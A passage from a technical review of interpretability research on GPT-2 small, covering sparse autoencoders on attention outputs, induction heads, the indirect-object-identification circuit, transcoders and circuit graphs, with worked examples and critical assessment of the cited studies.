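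Lee and Heimersheim tested whether end-to-end latents are more influential. They took latents that were not active in a text, added their directions to the stream at layer 6, and measured the change in the predictions. Latents from all three kinds of dictionary had more effect than completely random directions, but those from end-to-end training had no more effect than ordinary ones. Latents from the plain end-to-end version had the least effect of the three. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that its directions are spread more evenly over the space, including parts the model is less sensitive to. The result doesn't contradict the lower loss of end-to-end dictionaries, since the test adds latents to texts where they were not active, but it shows that a dictionary can support better predictions without its individual directions having more effect.

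### The part that remains unexplained

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error shrinks as dictionaries grow but seems to approach a floor above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the remaining error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, and usually more of the variation in its magnitude. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the part that no linear function could predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided L0 was the same. This part also raised the model's loss in proportion to its magnitude. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens. Gurnee found a similar overlap between dictionaries for different layers of GPT-2 small.

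*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the usual measure, the share of total variance explained, can greatly understate what autoencoders miss in GPT-2. At the middle layer, 97% of the variance lies along a single direction, again because of a few huge activations. TopK autoencoders reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and so explain 99.6% of the total variance, but they miss about 14% of the variance in all other directions. Braun and colleagues' layer-10 result suggests that most of the useful information is in those other directions.

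The same direction distorts rankings of latents by how much damage their ablation causes. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most damaging latents had no match in another training run. Many of them jointly rebuild the dominant direction, and their remaining components cancel out. Ablating one breaks the cancellation, which harms the model even if the latent represents nothing in particular. With a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the method Bloom used, all of the top 50 had a match. The problem therefore probably affects res-jb much less than OpenAI's TopK dictionaries, although OpenAI's rescaling of the input may reduce it in those dictionaries too.

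One could also change the model to suit the dictionary. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) fine-tune the language model around an already trained autoencoder, using Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. This may help build a model that runs on interpretable parts, but anyone using it to study GPT-2 small would be studying a slightly different model.

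## What attention-output autoencoders show about the attention heads

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a res-jb latent doesn't show which attention head, if any, produced it. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' outputs so that they could link each latent to particular heads and to the words those heads read from. They used these autoencoders to describe all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, work out how two similar heads differ, and study an unexplained step in the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

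### Training on a whole layer of heads

At each token, an attention head uses its attention weights to average the 64-number value vectors from every position so far. Let $z_j$ be the result for head $j$. The layer concatenates its 12 results into 768 numbers, and a matrix turns these into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the 768 numbers before this step, because the matrix mixes the heads together.

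Each layer has one autoencoder for all its heads, because several heads may compute something jointly. In a two-layer model from the same study, three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a latent for questions starting with "Which".

The GPT-2 small dictionaries have an L0 between 3 and 21. They recover 76% to 99% of the loss relative to setting the layer's attention output to zero. These percentages aren't comparable with those for the residual stream, because zeroing one layer's attention output raises the loss much less than zeroing the residual stream. Two of the researchers inspected 30 random live latents from each layer and found a clear pattern in 80% of them on average. The figure was 97% at layers 0, 2 and 4 but 60% at layer 8, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 77%.

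### Tracing a latent to heads and words

A latent's decoder direction $d_i$ also has 768 numbers, so one can cut it into 12 slices, one for each head. The share of latent $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of that head's slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

This share depends only on the weights and is the same for every text. To explain why a latent is active on a particular token, Kissane and colleagues instead split up the encoder's sum. Leaving out biases, the latent's value before the ReLU is

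$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_j w_{i,j} \cdot z_j = \sum_j \sum_s A_{j,s}\,(w_{i,j} \cdot v_{j,s}),$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the slice of the encoder vector for head $j$, $A_{j,s}$ is the attention that head $j$ pays to position $s$, and $v_{j,s}$ is the value vector it takes from there. Each term is the contribution of one head reading one word.

Take two heads, A and B, with two numbers each. Suppose a latent's decoder slices are (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6), and the encoder uses the same numbers. By weights, head A has a share of 0.8/1.4, or 57%. Now suppose the heads can read from two words, "Mary" and "and":

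| Head and word | Attention | Value vector | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, "Mary" | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 0.08 |
| A, "and" | 0.9 | (2, 0) | 1.44 |
| B, "Mary" | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B, "and" | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.30 |

The contributions add up to 1.82. The word "and" accounts for 96% of the total. Head A accounts for 84%, well above its share by weights, which is quick to compute but only approximates what a head does on real text.

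A check on head 6.9 (layer 6, head 9, both counted from 0) suggests that the approximation is useful. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), the post that announced the dictionaries, describes the check. Head 6.9 is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The researchers selected 158 latents with at least half their weight in this head. Of these, 117 passed a test for induction, meaning that they usually became active just before a repeat of the token they promote but not before its first occurrence. No latent passed in a random sample with less than 20% of their weight in the head.

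Kissane and colleagues also traced further back. They used res-jb to split the residual stream at the source token into latents, then looked for the earlier attention layers that had written them. In "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", a layer-3 latent active on "She" draws on the token "anda". Two res-jb latents at that token contribute, one for names ending in "anda" and one for "Amanda".

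Other traces are less complete. For "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", a layer-10 latent draws mainly on the word "is", where the reconstruction error contributes more than any single res-jb latent. Tracing one of those latents further back leads mostly to an MLP layer, which the method can't trace through because the layer isn't linear. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so it shows what a head copied from a word but not why the head attended to that word.

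### The survey of all 144 heads

For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten latents with the largest share of their weight in that head, read their dashboards and noted any common theme. He mostly didn't know which heads other researchers had already studied, which makes his agreement with their findings stronger evidence.

| Layers | What the latents typically respond to | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
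| 0–3 | single words, word pairs, particular nouns | 2.3: short phrases after "both", "all" or "every" |
| 4–6 | verbs, grammatical structures, repeated text | 6.3: active verbs after a comma |
| 7–9 | reasoning, time and distance, specific concepts | 8.1: copying prepositions from earlier text |
| 10–11 | timing and hypothetical statements, then mostly grammar | 10.5: words such as "if", "since" and "would" |

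Kissane and colleagues conclude that the latents become more abstract towards the middle layers and less abstract near the end. But the kinds found in early layers never disappear, and the late layers still have many latents for single words. The trend also depends on one person's judgment of what is abstract.

The later paper *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) assigns 36 of the heads to the classes that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit, including heads that were not in the original circuit. As a partial check, the table compares some of the paper's labels with the survey's descriptions.

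| Head | Class in the later list | Survey description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | duplicate token | duplicate token (9 of 10 latents) |
| 4.11 | previous token | previous token (all 10) |
| 7.10 | induction | induction |
| 2.9 | previous token | an entity followed by what it did |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | phrases of reasoning and justification |
| 10.6 | backup name mover | official titles |

The first three agree. The two labels for 2.9 may also be compatible, because one describes where the head attends and the other what its latents respond to. A head that attends to the previous word could well produce latents that are active after the name of a government or a court.

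Wang and colleagues named heads 7.9 and 10.6 after their role in one kind of sentence, while the survey draws on ordinary web text, where choosing between two names is rare. Both descriptions can be right if the IOI role is a small part of what each head does. In that case, "S-inhibition head" would be wrong as a general description of 7.9. But someone relying on the survey alone would have missed the IOI role, since ten latents are a tiny sample. Each layer has at least 24,576 latents for 12 heads, or about 2,000 per head.

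### How many heads have several roles

Krzyzanowski found 14 heads whose ten latents were all closely related. Another eight had only one or two exceptions, and four had latents in exactly two groups. The remaining 118 were more mixed. Kissane and colleagues estimate that 90% of heads have several roles, which counts every head except the first 14. Counting the eight heads with one or two exceptions as having a single role lowers the estimate to 85%.

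They describe the 90% as a lower bound because one unrelated latent is enough to show that a head has a second role, and a head could still have one even if all ten of its latents are related. But this assumes that the person inspecting the latents notices every connection between them. For example, all ten latents for head 5.10 respond to the topic of a text and promote related words. Krzyzanowski counted the head as having several roles because some of the topics were unrelated, but one could also call it a general topic head.

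Latents with no clear meaning could also make a head look mixed. Suppose every head had a single role, but each of its ten latents had a 20% chance of being unreadable, as in the random samples. Then $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of heads would have ten matching latents, close to the 9.7% in the survey, but 57% would have one or two exceptions, compared with 5.6% in the survey. Unreadable latents therefore can't explain the result by themselves, unless they are far more common in the survey than in the random samples.

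Kissane and colleagues tested one mixed head, 10.2, with a method that didn't use a dictionary. The head's latents had suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. The researchers wrote prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. The later list also includes 10.2 as a backup name mover, so it has at least three roles.

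Some heads do seem to have one main role. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 lowers that word's probability. This behavior accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect across the training distribution. The attention dictionary for layer 10 contains latents of this kind, and head 10.7 has the largest share in them. However, the survey's published list of notable heads does not include it.

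In the survey, name mover 9.9 mostly copies names, with some induction, and is a candidate for having a single role. But *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the head's weight matrices into separate directions and finds three functions on the IOI task: recognizing entities, favouring new ones and inhibiting others. These could still be seen as steps in a single job, choosing which name to copy, since what counts as one role depends partly on how broadly it is described.

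A head's role may also depend on which other heads are working. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) repeatedly learned which heads to leave on or turn off in four other language models. Across the tasks, 84.0% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run, but only a small fraction did so in every run. A fixed list of roles, such as the survey's, can't capture this dependence. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with a second reader or a different set of dictionaries, so its descriptions are best treated as hypotheses about individual heads.

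### Two induction heads that need different evidence

Language models often have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. Kissane and colleagues compared two in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5. Each has a latent that predicts a hyphen when the current token was followed by one earlier in the text. When the latent for 5.5 was active, usually only the last token matched the earlier passage, while at least two tokens in a row matched for 5.1. This suggested that 5.1 requires a longer match before it predicts a repeat.

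The idea was tested on random tokens by measuring each head's average attention to the token that should come next if the earlier passage repeats. With one matching token, head 5.5 scored about 0.7 and head 5.1 scored below 0.3. With two or more, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7.

Kissane and colleagues also found the difference in real text. They took passages with a long match and replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, which left a match of one token. The score for 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43. They also measured how much each head directly raised the logit of the correct token. This effect rose sharply with longer matches for 5.1 but changed little for 5.5.

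A common test for induction heads would have hidden this difference. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy. After the first token or so of the copy, every match is long, so both kinds of head should score well. The latents suggested a variable that the researchers then controlled directly. None of the tests used a dictionary, so the result no longer depends on whether the latents match features of the model or on how anyone labelled them.

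This result mostly extends earlier work rather than correcting it. Other researchers had already found induction with longer matches in a two-layer model, but both of that model's induction heads did it, whereas the two heads in GPT-2 small specialize. Requiring two matching tokens is useful because a common word such as "the" has many earlier occurrences and gives little basis for choosing which one to continue from.

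This explains how the two heads differ, but not why GPT-2 small has so many induction heads. The 2026 list has six, including these two, and doesn't distinguish them by the length of match they need. Some of the heads may also be unnecessary. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to use sparser attention, after which far fewer heads accounted for 90% of its behaviour on a copying task. This shows that a model can copy with fewer heads, though the extra training may have changed how it copies.

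### The word "and" in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found that heads pass on two kinds of information from the second "John" in an IOI sentence: the name itself and a positional signal that points to the first "John". They didn't determine what the positional signal represents. It could have been the distance between the two occurrences, position in the text or the order of the names.

Kissane and colleagues first checked whether their dictionaries preserve the model's performance on the task. Replacing the attention output with its reconstruction left the logit difference almost unchanged at layers 1 to 6 but noticeably reduced it at layers 0, 7 and 8. From layer 9 on, the logit difference rose, but the model's predictions as a whole changed so much that the rise isn't a good sign. The dictionaries could therefore help with only the middle of the circuit.

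Hundreds of latents in the layer-5 dictionary were active at the second "John" on at least one prompt. The researchers ablated them one at a time, and only three of these ablations lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average. Latents 7,515 and 27,535 matter when the first clause reads "John and Mary", and 44,256 matters when it reads "Mary and John". All three are active on repeated words, and their dashboards suggest that their activation also depends on whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and". The researchers found similar latents at layers 3 and 6.

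They tested the hypothesis again without the dictionary. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from an altered sentence, then measured the share of the logit difference that remained, where 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero.

| Change in the altered sentence | Logit difference remaining |
| --- | --- |
| new names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions | 93% |
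| "and" replaced by "plus" | 68% |
| "and" replaced by "with" | 47% |
| "and" replaced by "alongside" | 44% |
| "and" replaced by "including" | 29% |

The first row is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on absolute position or distance, because both changed and it still chose the right name. The order of the names stayed the same, so the model could still be relying on that. The other rows are evidence against this, because they keep the order and change only one word, yet the model does much worse.

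Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal depends solely on whether the name came before or after "and". "Solely" seems too strong, because between 29% and 68% of the logit difference remains when outputs from a sentence with "alongside" are put into a run on a sentence with "and". Some of it could come from the order of the names or from their identity. The replacement also mixes outputs from two different sentences, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 small would fail if the sentence used "alongside" throughout.

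A simpler possibility is that latents 7,515 and 27,535 represent only that "and" immediately followed the current word's earlier occurrence. GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, so its activations at the first "John" in "John and Mary" contain no information about the "and" that follows. An induction head instead attends to the next word, which here is "and" itself. A sentence with "John Smith and Mary" would help to distinguish the two interpretations, since "John" still comes before "and" but the next word is "Smith".

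The same reasoning shows that one of the labels has the word order backwards. In the examples for one layer-3 latent, the latent is active on repeated words whose earlier occurrence came after "and". Kissane and colleagues instead describe it as active on repeated words that "and" or "or" previously followed. Their description can't be right, because the latent gets its information from the earlier occurrence itself, where the model hasn't yet read the next word.

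The latents also led to a correction later in the circuit. Wang and colleagues named the S-inhibition heads for steering attention away from the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues traced one path, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9, and calculated which pairs of latents affect the attention to the second name in the clause. They used res-jb latents to describe the word that the name mover attends to. Two of these, which are active on names after "and", accounted for most of that word's effect on the attention.

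The pairs lower attention to the name after "and" in "Mary and John", as the heads' name suggests, but raise it in "John and Mary", which favours the correct answer directly. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in this part of the attention score over 100 prompts, compared with about 15% for all terms involving reconstruction error. This is good evidence that head 8.6 does more than inhibit, but it covers only one path, and the researchers calculated the effect but did not test it by intervention.

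### Later evidence on the positional signal

More than one observation supports the dependence on "and". Kissane and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues found similar latents at about the same time, and that Keith Wynroe independently made related observations. Neither report led anyone to repeat the sentence experiments with different controls.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, came closest to a retest. They divided the residual stream into perpendicular subspaces without using an autoencoder. In the residual stream after layer 6, at the second "John", they replaced one subspace at a time with its value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. The effects were concentrated in a few subspaces, with a Gini coefficient of 0.71 (0 means the effect is evenly spread, and values near 1 mean one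 subspace has nearly all of it). This is evidence for a distinct positional signal. But Huang and Hahn treat "before or after the other name" and "followed by 'and' or 'went'" as equivalent, so their test can't show which of the two the model represents.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines why the induction heads attend where they do, which attention-output latents don't explain. It splits the model's weights into components. Editing two of them, one for names and one for tokens that follow a name, removed the induction pattern entirely. This fits well with Kissane and colleagues' result, because a head could pick up the information about "and" at the token after a name.

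Other researchers still use the older description. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* defines position by whether the correct name comes first or second. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which uses the IOI circuit as a reference answer for automated researchers, describes the signal as the duplicate token's location. An automated researcher that correctly reported that the signal depends on "and" could therefore fail to match the reference answer.

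## Circuits traced with transcoders and feature graphs

Kissane and colleagues could trace a latent back through attention heads to particular words, but their traces stopped at MLP layers, which make 12 of the 24 updates to GPT-2 small's residual stream. In 2024, two groups closed this gap with transcoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can replace an MLP layer.

### Why an MLP layer blocks the trace

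Suppose one latent is active before an MLP layer and another after it, and we want to know how much the first contributes to the second. Let neuron $n$ have input weights $w_n$, bias $b_n$ and output vector $u_n$. If the later latent has encoder vector $e$, it receives

$$e \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{3072} (e \cdot u_n)\, g(w_n \cdot x + b_n)$$

from the layer, where $g$ is a nonlinear function. Every term depends on the whole stream $x$, so the effect of the earlier latent depends on what else is in the stream. Take a single neuron and treat $g$ as a ReLU (GPT-2 small uses a smoother function). If the neuron's input is −3 without the latent and the latent adds 2, the neuron stays off and the latent has no effect. If other latents have already raised the input to 0, the same latent raises the neuron's output by 2.

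Researchers can use ablation or gradients to measure one latent's effect on a later latent in a single text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that this isn't enough because the result may not hold for other texts. An experiment might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates some later latent in one text, but not whether English surnames do the same or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many texts gives a more general answer but loses what happened in any one of them.

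### How a transcoder removes the obstacle

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a ReLU sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output. Only the target in the loss changes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction and $z$ lists its latents' activations. The transcoder is also an MLP layer in its own right, just wider (24,576 latents instead of 3,072 neurons) and with few latents active at a time. It therefore still has a nonlinear function, but the function now acts on latents that a person can hopefully interpret. Between one latent and the next there is only addition.

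To see this, take latent $k$ in a later transcoder, with encoder vector $e_k$. If it is active, its activation is $e_k \cdot x' + b_k$, where $x'$ is the stream at that point. Because the stream is a running sum, $x'$ includes the output of the earlier MLP layer. Replacing that output with the transcoder's prediction gives

$$e_k \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx e_k \cdot \Big(\sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}\Big),$$

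where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Leaving out the bias, latent $i$ therefore contributes

$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_k).$$

The first factor depends on the text. The second is a fixed product of weights.

For a small example, let the stream have two dimensions and let the later latent have the encoder vector (1, 2) and a bias of −1. An earlier transcoder has three latents:

| Earlier latent | Decoder direction | Fixed product | Activation, contribution (text 1) | Activation, contribution (text 2) |
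| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish surname | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.0 | 3, 6.0 | 0, 0 |
| English surname | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2.0 |
| verb | (0.6, −0.8) | −1.0 | 1, −1.0 | 3, −3.0 |

If nothing else writes to the stream, the later latent has an activation of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 on text 1. On text 2 the sum is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it stays off. Ablations on text 1 would reveal nothing about English surnames, because the English-surname latent isn't active there. The fixed products show that this latent also pushes the later latent up, half as strongly.

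The formula has some limits. GPT-2 small rescales the stream before each layer by an amount that depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this scale as a constant measured from the activations. This changes the size of the contributions to a latent on a given token but not their order. There are also about 600 million pairs of latents between any two layers, and a large fixed product doesn't show that the two latents in a pair ever matter on the same text.

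The dot product of a latent's encoder vector with a token's embedding measures how strongly that token would activate the latent directly. Dunefsky and colleagues call this calculation, done for all 50,257 tokens, a de-embedding. For one layer-0 latent, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one latent on one token and calculate what every earlier latent, attention head and embedding contributes to its activation. They keep the strongest contributors, repeat the calculation for each, and merge the resulting paths into a graph.

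### Transcoders compared with ordinary autoencoders

Transcoders predicted the MLP layer's output as well as autoencoders trained on that output, or better, in all three models that Dunefsky and colleagues tested. The transcoder's task is harder, because the autoencoder is given the vector it has to reproduce. The researchers trained both kinds on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using 60 million tokens of OpenWebText and several sparsity penalties. They then replaced the MLP output with the output of each one and compared the model's loss at different values of L0. The transcoders' advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, the learning rate for both kinds was the one that worked best for transcoders, so better-tuned autoencoders might have outperformed them.

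They also compared how interpretable the latents are, but in Pythia-410M rather than GPT-2 small. A rater who didn't know which latents came from the transcoder judged 41 of its 50 interpretable, and 38 of 50 from an autoencoder on the MLP input. Of the interpretable latents, 16 from the autoencoder and 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

### Nine latents explained without reading the text

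If circuits built this way are informative, they should reveal what a latent responds to without a look at its dashboard. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on nine random latents from a layer-8 transcoder. They could see only the numbers of the prompts that activated a latent, not the tokens, but they could compute circuits on those prompts. Their explanations therefore came from activations as well as weights. In seven of the nine cases, they also ignored which layer-0 latents were active on the prompt, because these mostly respond to single tokens and would have revealed much of the text.

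Latent 355 was one of the two cases without this extra rule. On the token where it was most active, the strongest contributions came from layer-0 latents whose de-embeddings were semicolons. Attention heads brought in contributions from earlier tokens, including a year, a surname and an opening bracket. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in academic citations, and confirmed this from the texts.

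| Latent | Guess from the circuit | What the texts showed | Their verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 355 | semicolons in academic citations | the same | success |
| 1,447 | the word "All" | the same | success |
| 6,569 | "told" or "said in an interview" | the same | success |
| 4,911 | "though" or "although" at the start of a clause | the same | success |
| 6,414 | mostly unreadable, sometimes Cyrillic text | the same | success |
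| 235 | past-tense synonyms of "catch" | forms of "caught" | mostly a success |
| 2,725 | not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | the same, in any kind of text | mostly a success |
| 479 | phrases like "with a total estimated" | a wider range of local contexts | failure |
| 9,030 | biology as a subject of study | chemistry, psychology, economics and biology as subjects | failure |

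The researchers judged their own guesses and were a little inconsistent. They counted latent 6,414 as a success although nobody knows what it does, and counted a close guess for latent 9,030 as a failure. Still, guesses this specific would rarely be right by luck, so the circuits must contain information about what activates these latents.

Dunefsky and colleagues also ran a small test of the circuit in the citation case. Most of the latent's top examples have a comma before the year, but the circuit contained no latent for commas. The latent's activation was 12.5 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.1 on "(Leisman 1976;", so the comma had little effect and omitting it from the circuit was correct.

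### The greater-than circuit

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns most of the probability to two-digit endings above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this behaviour in 2023 and found that the layer-10 MLP plays an important part, which they described neuron by neuron. They scored the model with the probability difference

$$\sum_{y' > y} p_{y'} - \sum_{y' \le y} p_{y'},$$

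where $y$ is the starting year's last two digits and $p_{y'}$ is the probability of ending $y'$. It is 1 if all the probability is on later years and −1 if none of it is.

Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with transcoders on all 100 prompts from 1700 to 1799. The main path again led through the layer-10 MLP, which received the year through attention head 9.1. Using only weights, they then identified the layer-0 latents with the largest connections to the important layer-10 latents through that head. The top tokens in these latents' de-embeddings included two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

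The three layer-10 latents that varied most across the prompts each respond to starting years in a certain range, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. A few such latents with different ranges could together produce the greater-than behaviour.

To compare the transcoder's latents with the layer's neurons, they kept only the $k$ latents or neurons that varied most, set the rest to zero and measured the probability difference. With fewer than 24 units, the latents did better. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, while doing the same with neurons took many more. Adding the 24th latent, number 5,315, made performance drop sharply. This latent raises the logits of all years about equally, and when it was left out, the transcoder kept its advantage up to a larger $k$. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer's performance.

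This is good evidence for a more compact description, but the comparison is not quite like for like. Dunefsky and colleagues removed latent 5,315 after seeing that it did harm. They also ranked units by how much they vary, so a neuron that matters could rank low. The agreement with Hanna and colleagues on head 9.1 and the layer-10 MLP is more secure, because it comes from two different methods.

### Linear computation graphs

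Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, developed transcoders for the same purpose and combined them with autoencoders for the attention layers. They trained a dictionary on each of the 12 attention outputs and at 24 residual-stream sites, before every attention and MLP layer. They also trained a transcoder, which they call a skip SAE, for each MLP layer. Each dictionary has 24,576 latents and took about 20 hours to train on a billion tokens.

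With the attention weights fixed, every active latent is a weighted sum of earlier latents, so the model's computation on a given text forms a linear graph. The nodes are the active latents, and the connections are fixed products like the one above. Because the graph is linear, an output such as a logit equals the sum of the contributions from the embeddings and the reconstruction errors, which are the graph's starting points.

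The full graph is too large to read. The usual way to prune it is to calculate every node's contribution to the output and then remove the nodes with small contributions, but some of a node's contribution may pass through other nodes that are also removed. Ge and colleagues work backwards from the output and remove nodes with small contributions as they reach them, so that an earlier node's contribution includes only the paths that remain. On 20 IOI prompts, this recovered more of the logit than the usual method with the same number of nodes.

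They can score a pruned graph by adding up the contributions of its starting points, without changing anything in the model. They point out that this avoids the backup heads that complicate ablation experiments. But the score only describes how contributions add up in one forward pass, not what the model would do without the parts they left out.

Their simplest circuit explains a layer-1 latent that is active inside square brackets, and more so when they are nested. In "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a layer-0 latent for opening brackets raises its activation, and another for closing brackets lowers it. At the "3", the opening brackets contribute 314% of the final activation, and the closing bracket cancels most of the excess. On average, 84% of the positive contribution comes through attention head 1.1, which attends to brackets regardless of the current token.

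Ge and colleagues also traced induction in a sentence that contains "video in WebM" twice. At the second "Web", a latent predicts "M". A layer-0 latent for "M" at the first occurrence supplies 35% of that latent's activation, and seven related latents supply another 33%, mostly through head 5.1. To explain why the head attends there, they split its attention score into contributions from pairs of latents. The main pairs match "Web" at the current token with "the previous token was Web" at the first "M". The latent at "M" gets its information mainly through head 2.2, a previous-token head.

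This account is probably incomplete. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 attends much more strongly when at least two tokens match, and here "in" matches as well as "Web". Pairs that involve only "Web" don't explain why a longer match strengthens attention. A single sentence can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same attention on it.

### What the graphs add on indirect object identification

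Ge and colleagues built graphs for one sentence of each order, "John and Mary" and "Mary and John", both continuing with "went to the store, John gave the bag to". The heads in the graphs largely agree with the ones Wang and colleagues found, and are much the same for both sentences. The latents differ:

| Step | "John and Mary" | "Mary and John" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At "Mary" | a latent marks a name that follows "and" | a latent marks the first mention of an important name or object |
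| At the second "John" | a latent registers that "and" came right after the first "John" | a latent registers that a pair joined by "and" had just ended |
| At the final "to" | a latent looks for a name that follows "and" | a latent looks for the important name |
| Name mover heads | attend to "Mary" and copy it | attend to "Mary" and copy it |

The two circuits differ in the steps between the latents for individual words and the name mover latents. Ge and colleagues say that the circuits consist of completely different latents, but they list these two groups as playing the same part in both.

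These graphs, which come from different dictionaries, support Kissane and colleagues' finding that the model uses the word "and" to tell the names apart. In both sentences, the second "John" gets its information from the token after the first "John", where the model has already read "and". This fits the simpler of the readings still open for the "John and Mary" latents, that they represent only which word came next.

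The second graph also suggests an experiment. The model processes "Mary" without access to the "and" that follows, so at that point it marks the name only as important. Ge and colleagues note that another important name earlier in the text could therefore be an equally good answer. They did not test this, and they describe their reading of the graphs as non-rigorous.

### Are transcoder latents neurons in disguise?

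Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons, which researchers had hoped to replace. They called a latent a neuron feature if its encoder vector and decoder direction had cosine similarities above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output weights, respectively, of the same neuron in the layer.

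They studied 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, none of them for GPT-2 small. In a late layer of Gemma 3 1B, only 5.9% of the latents were neuron copies, but they accounted for 57.9% of all activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Copies were much rarer in early layers.

The neuron copies also seem to be the more reliable part of the dictionary. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders of about 32,000 latents from different seeds, 9,800 latents appeared in both, and 7,600 of these were neuron copies. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. The alignment was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for the neuron copies alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining latents. In one type of transcoder, many of these remaining latents had stayed close to their random starting directions.

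The other latents still have some use. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases separately.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to GPT-2 small. The newer models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the residual stream, while GPT-2 small's neurons use only one. The greater-than result also gives some reason for doubt. If the best layer-10 latents were copies of neurons, the same number of neurons should have done about as well, unless ranking by variance picked the wrong ones. Comparing each latent's weights with those of the layer's 3,072 neurons would be an easy, direct test. If the greater-than latents were copies, the transcoder would mainly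 have helped to find the right neurons.

### Graphs learned by regression

A transcoder gives connections from weights. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, estimate them from data with a method called CircuitLasso. They used OpenAI's residual-stream dictionaries for GPT-2 small and ran the model on 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. For two layers with latent activations $Z_i$ and $Z_j$, they fitted

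$$\hat{A}_{i,j} = \arg\min_A \lVert Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1,$$

which predicts each later latent from as few earlier ones as possible. They also predicted the grammaticality label from the last layer's latents, then followed the strongest connections back.

One path for words ending in "-self" runs through latents 15,186, 9,592, 2,985, 6,368 and 20,726 in layers 8 to 12 (apparently numbered from 1). Balcells and colleagues found similar chains in res-jb using correlations. Some latents combine or narrow what earlier latents respond to. For example, latent 6,368 responds only to "himself", although its main predecessor also responds to other "-self" words.

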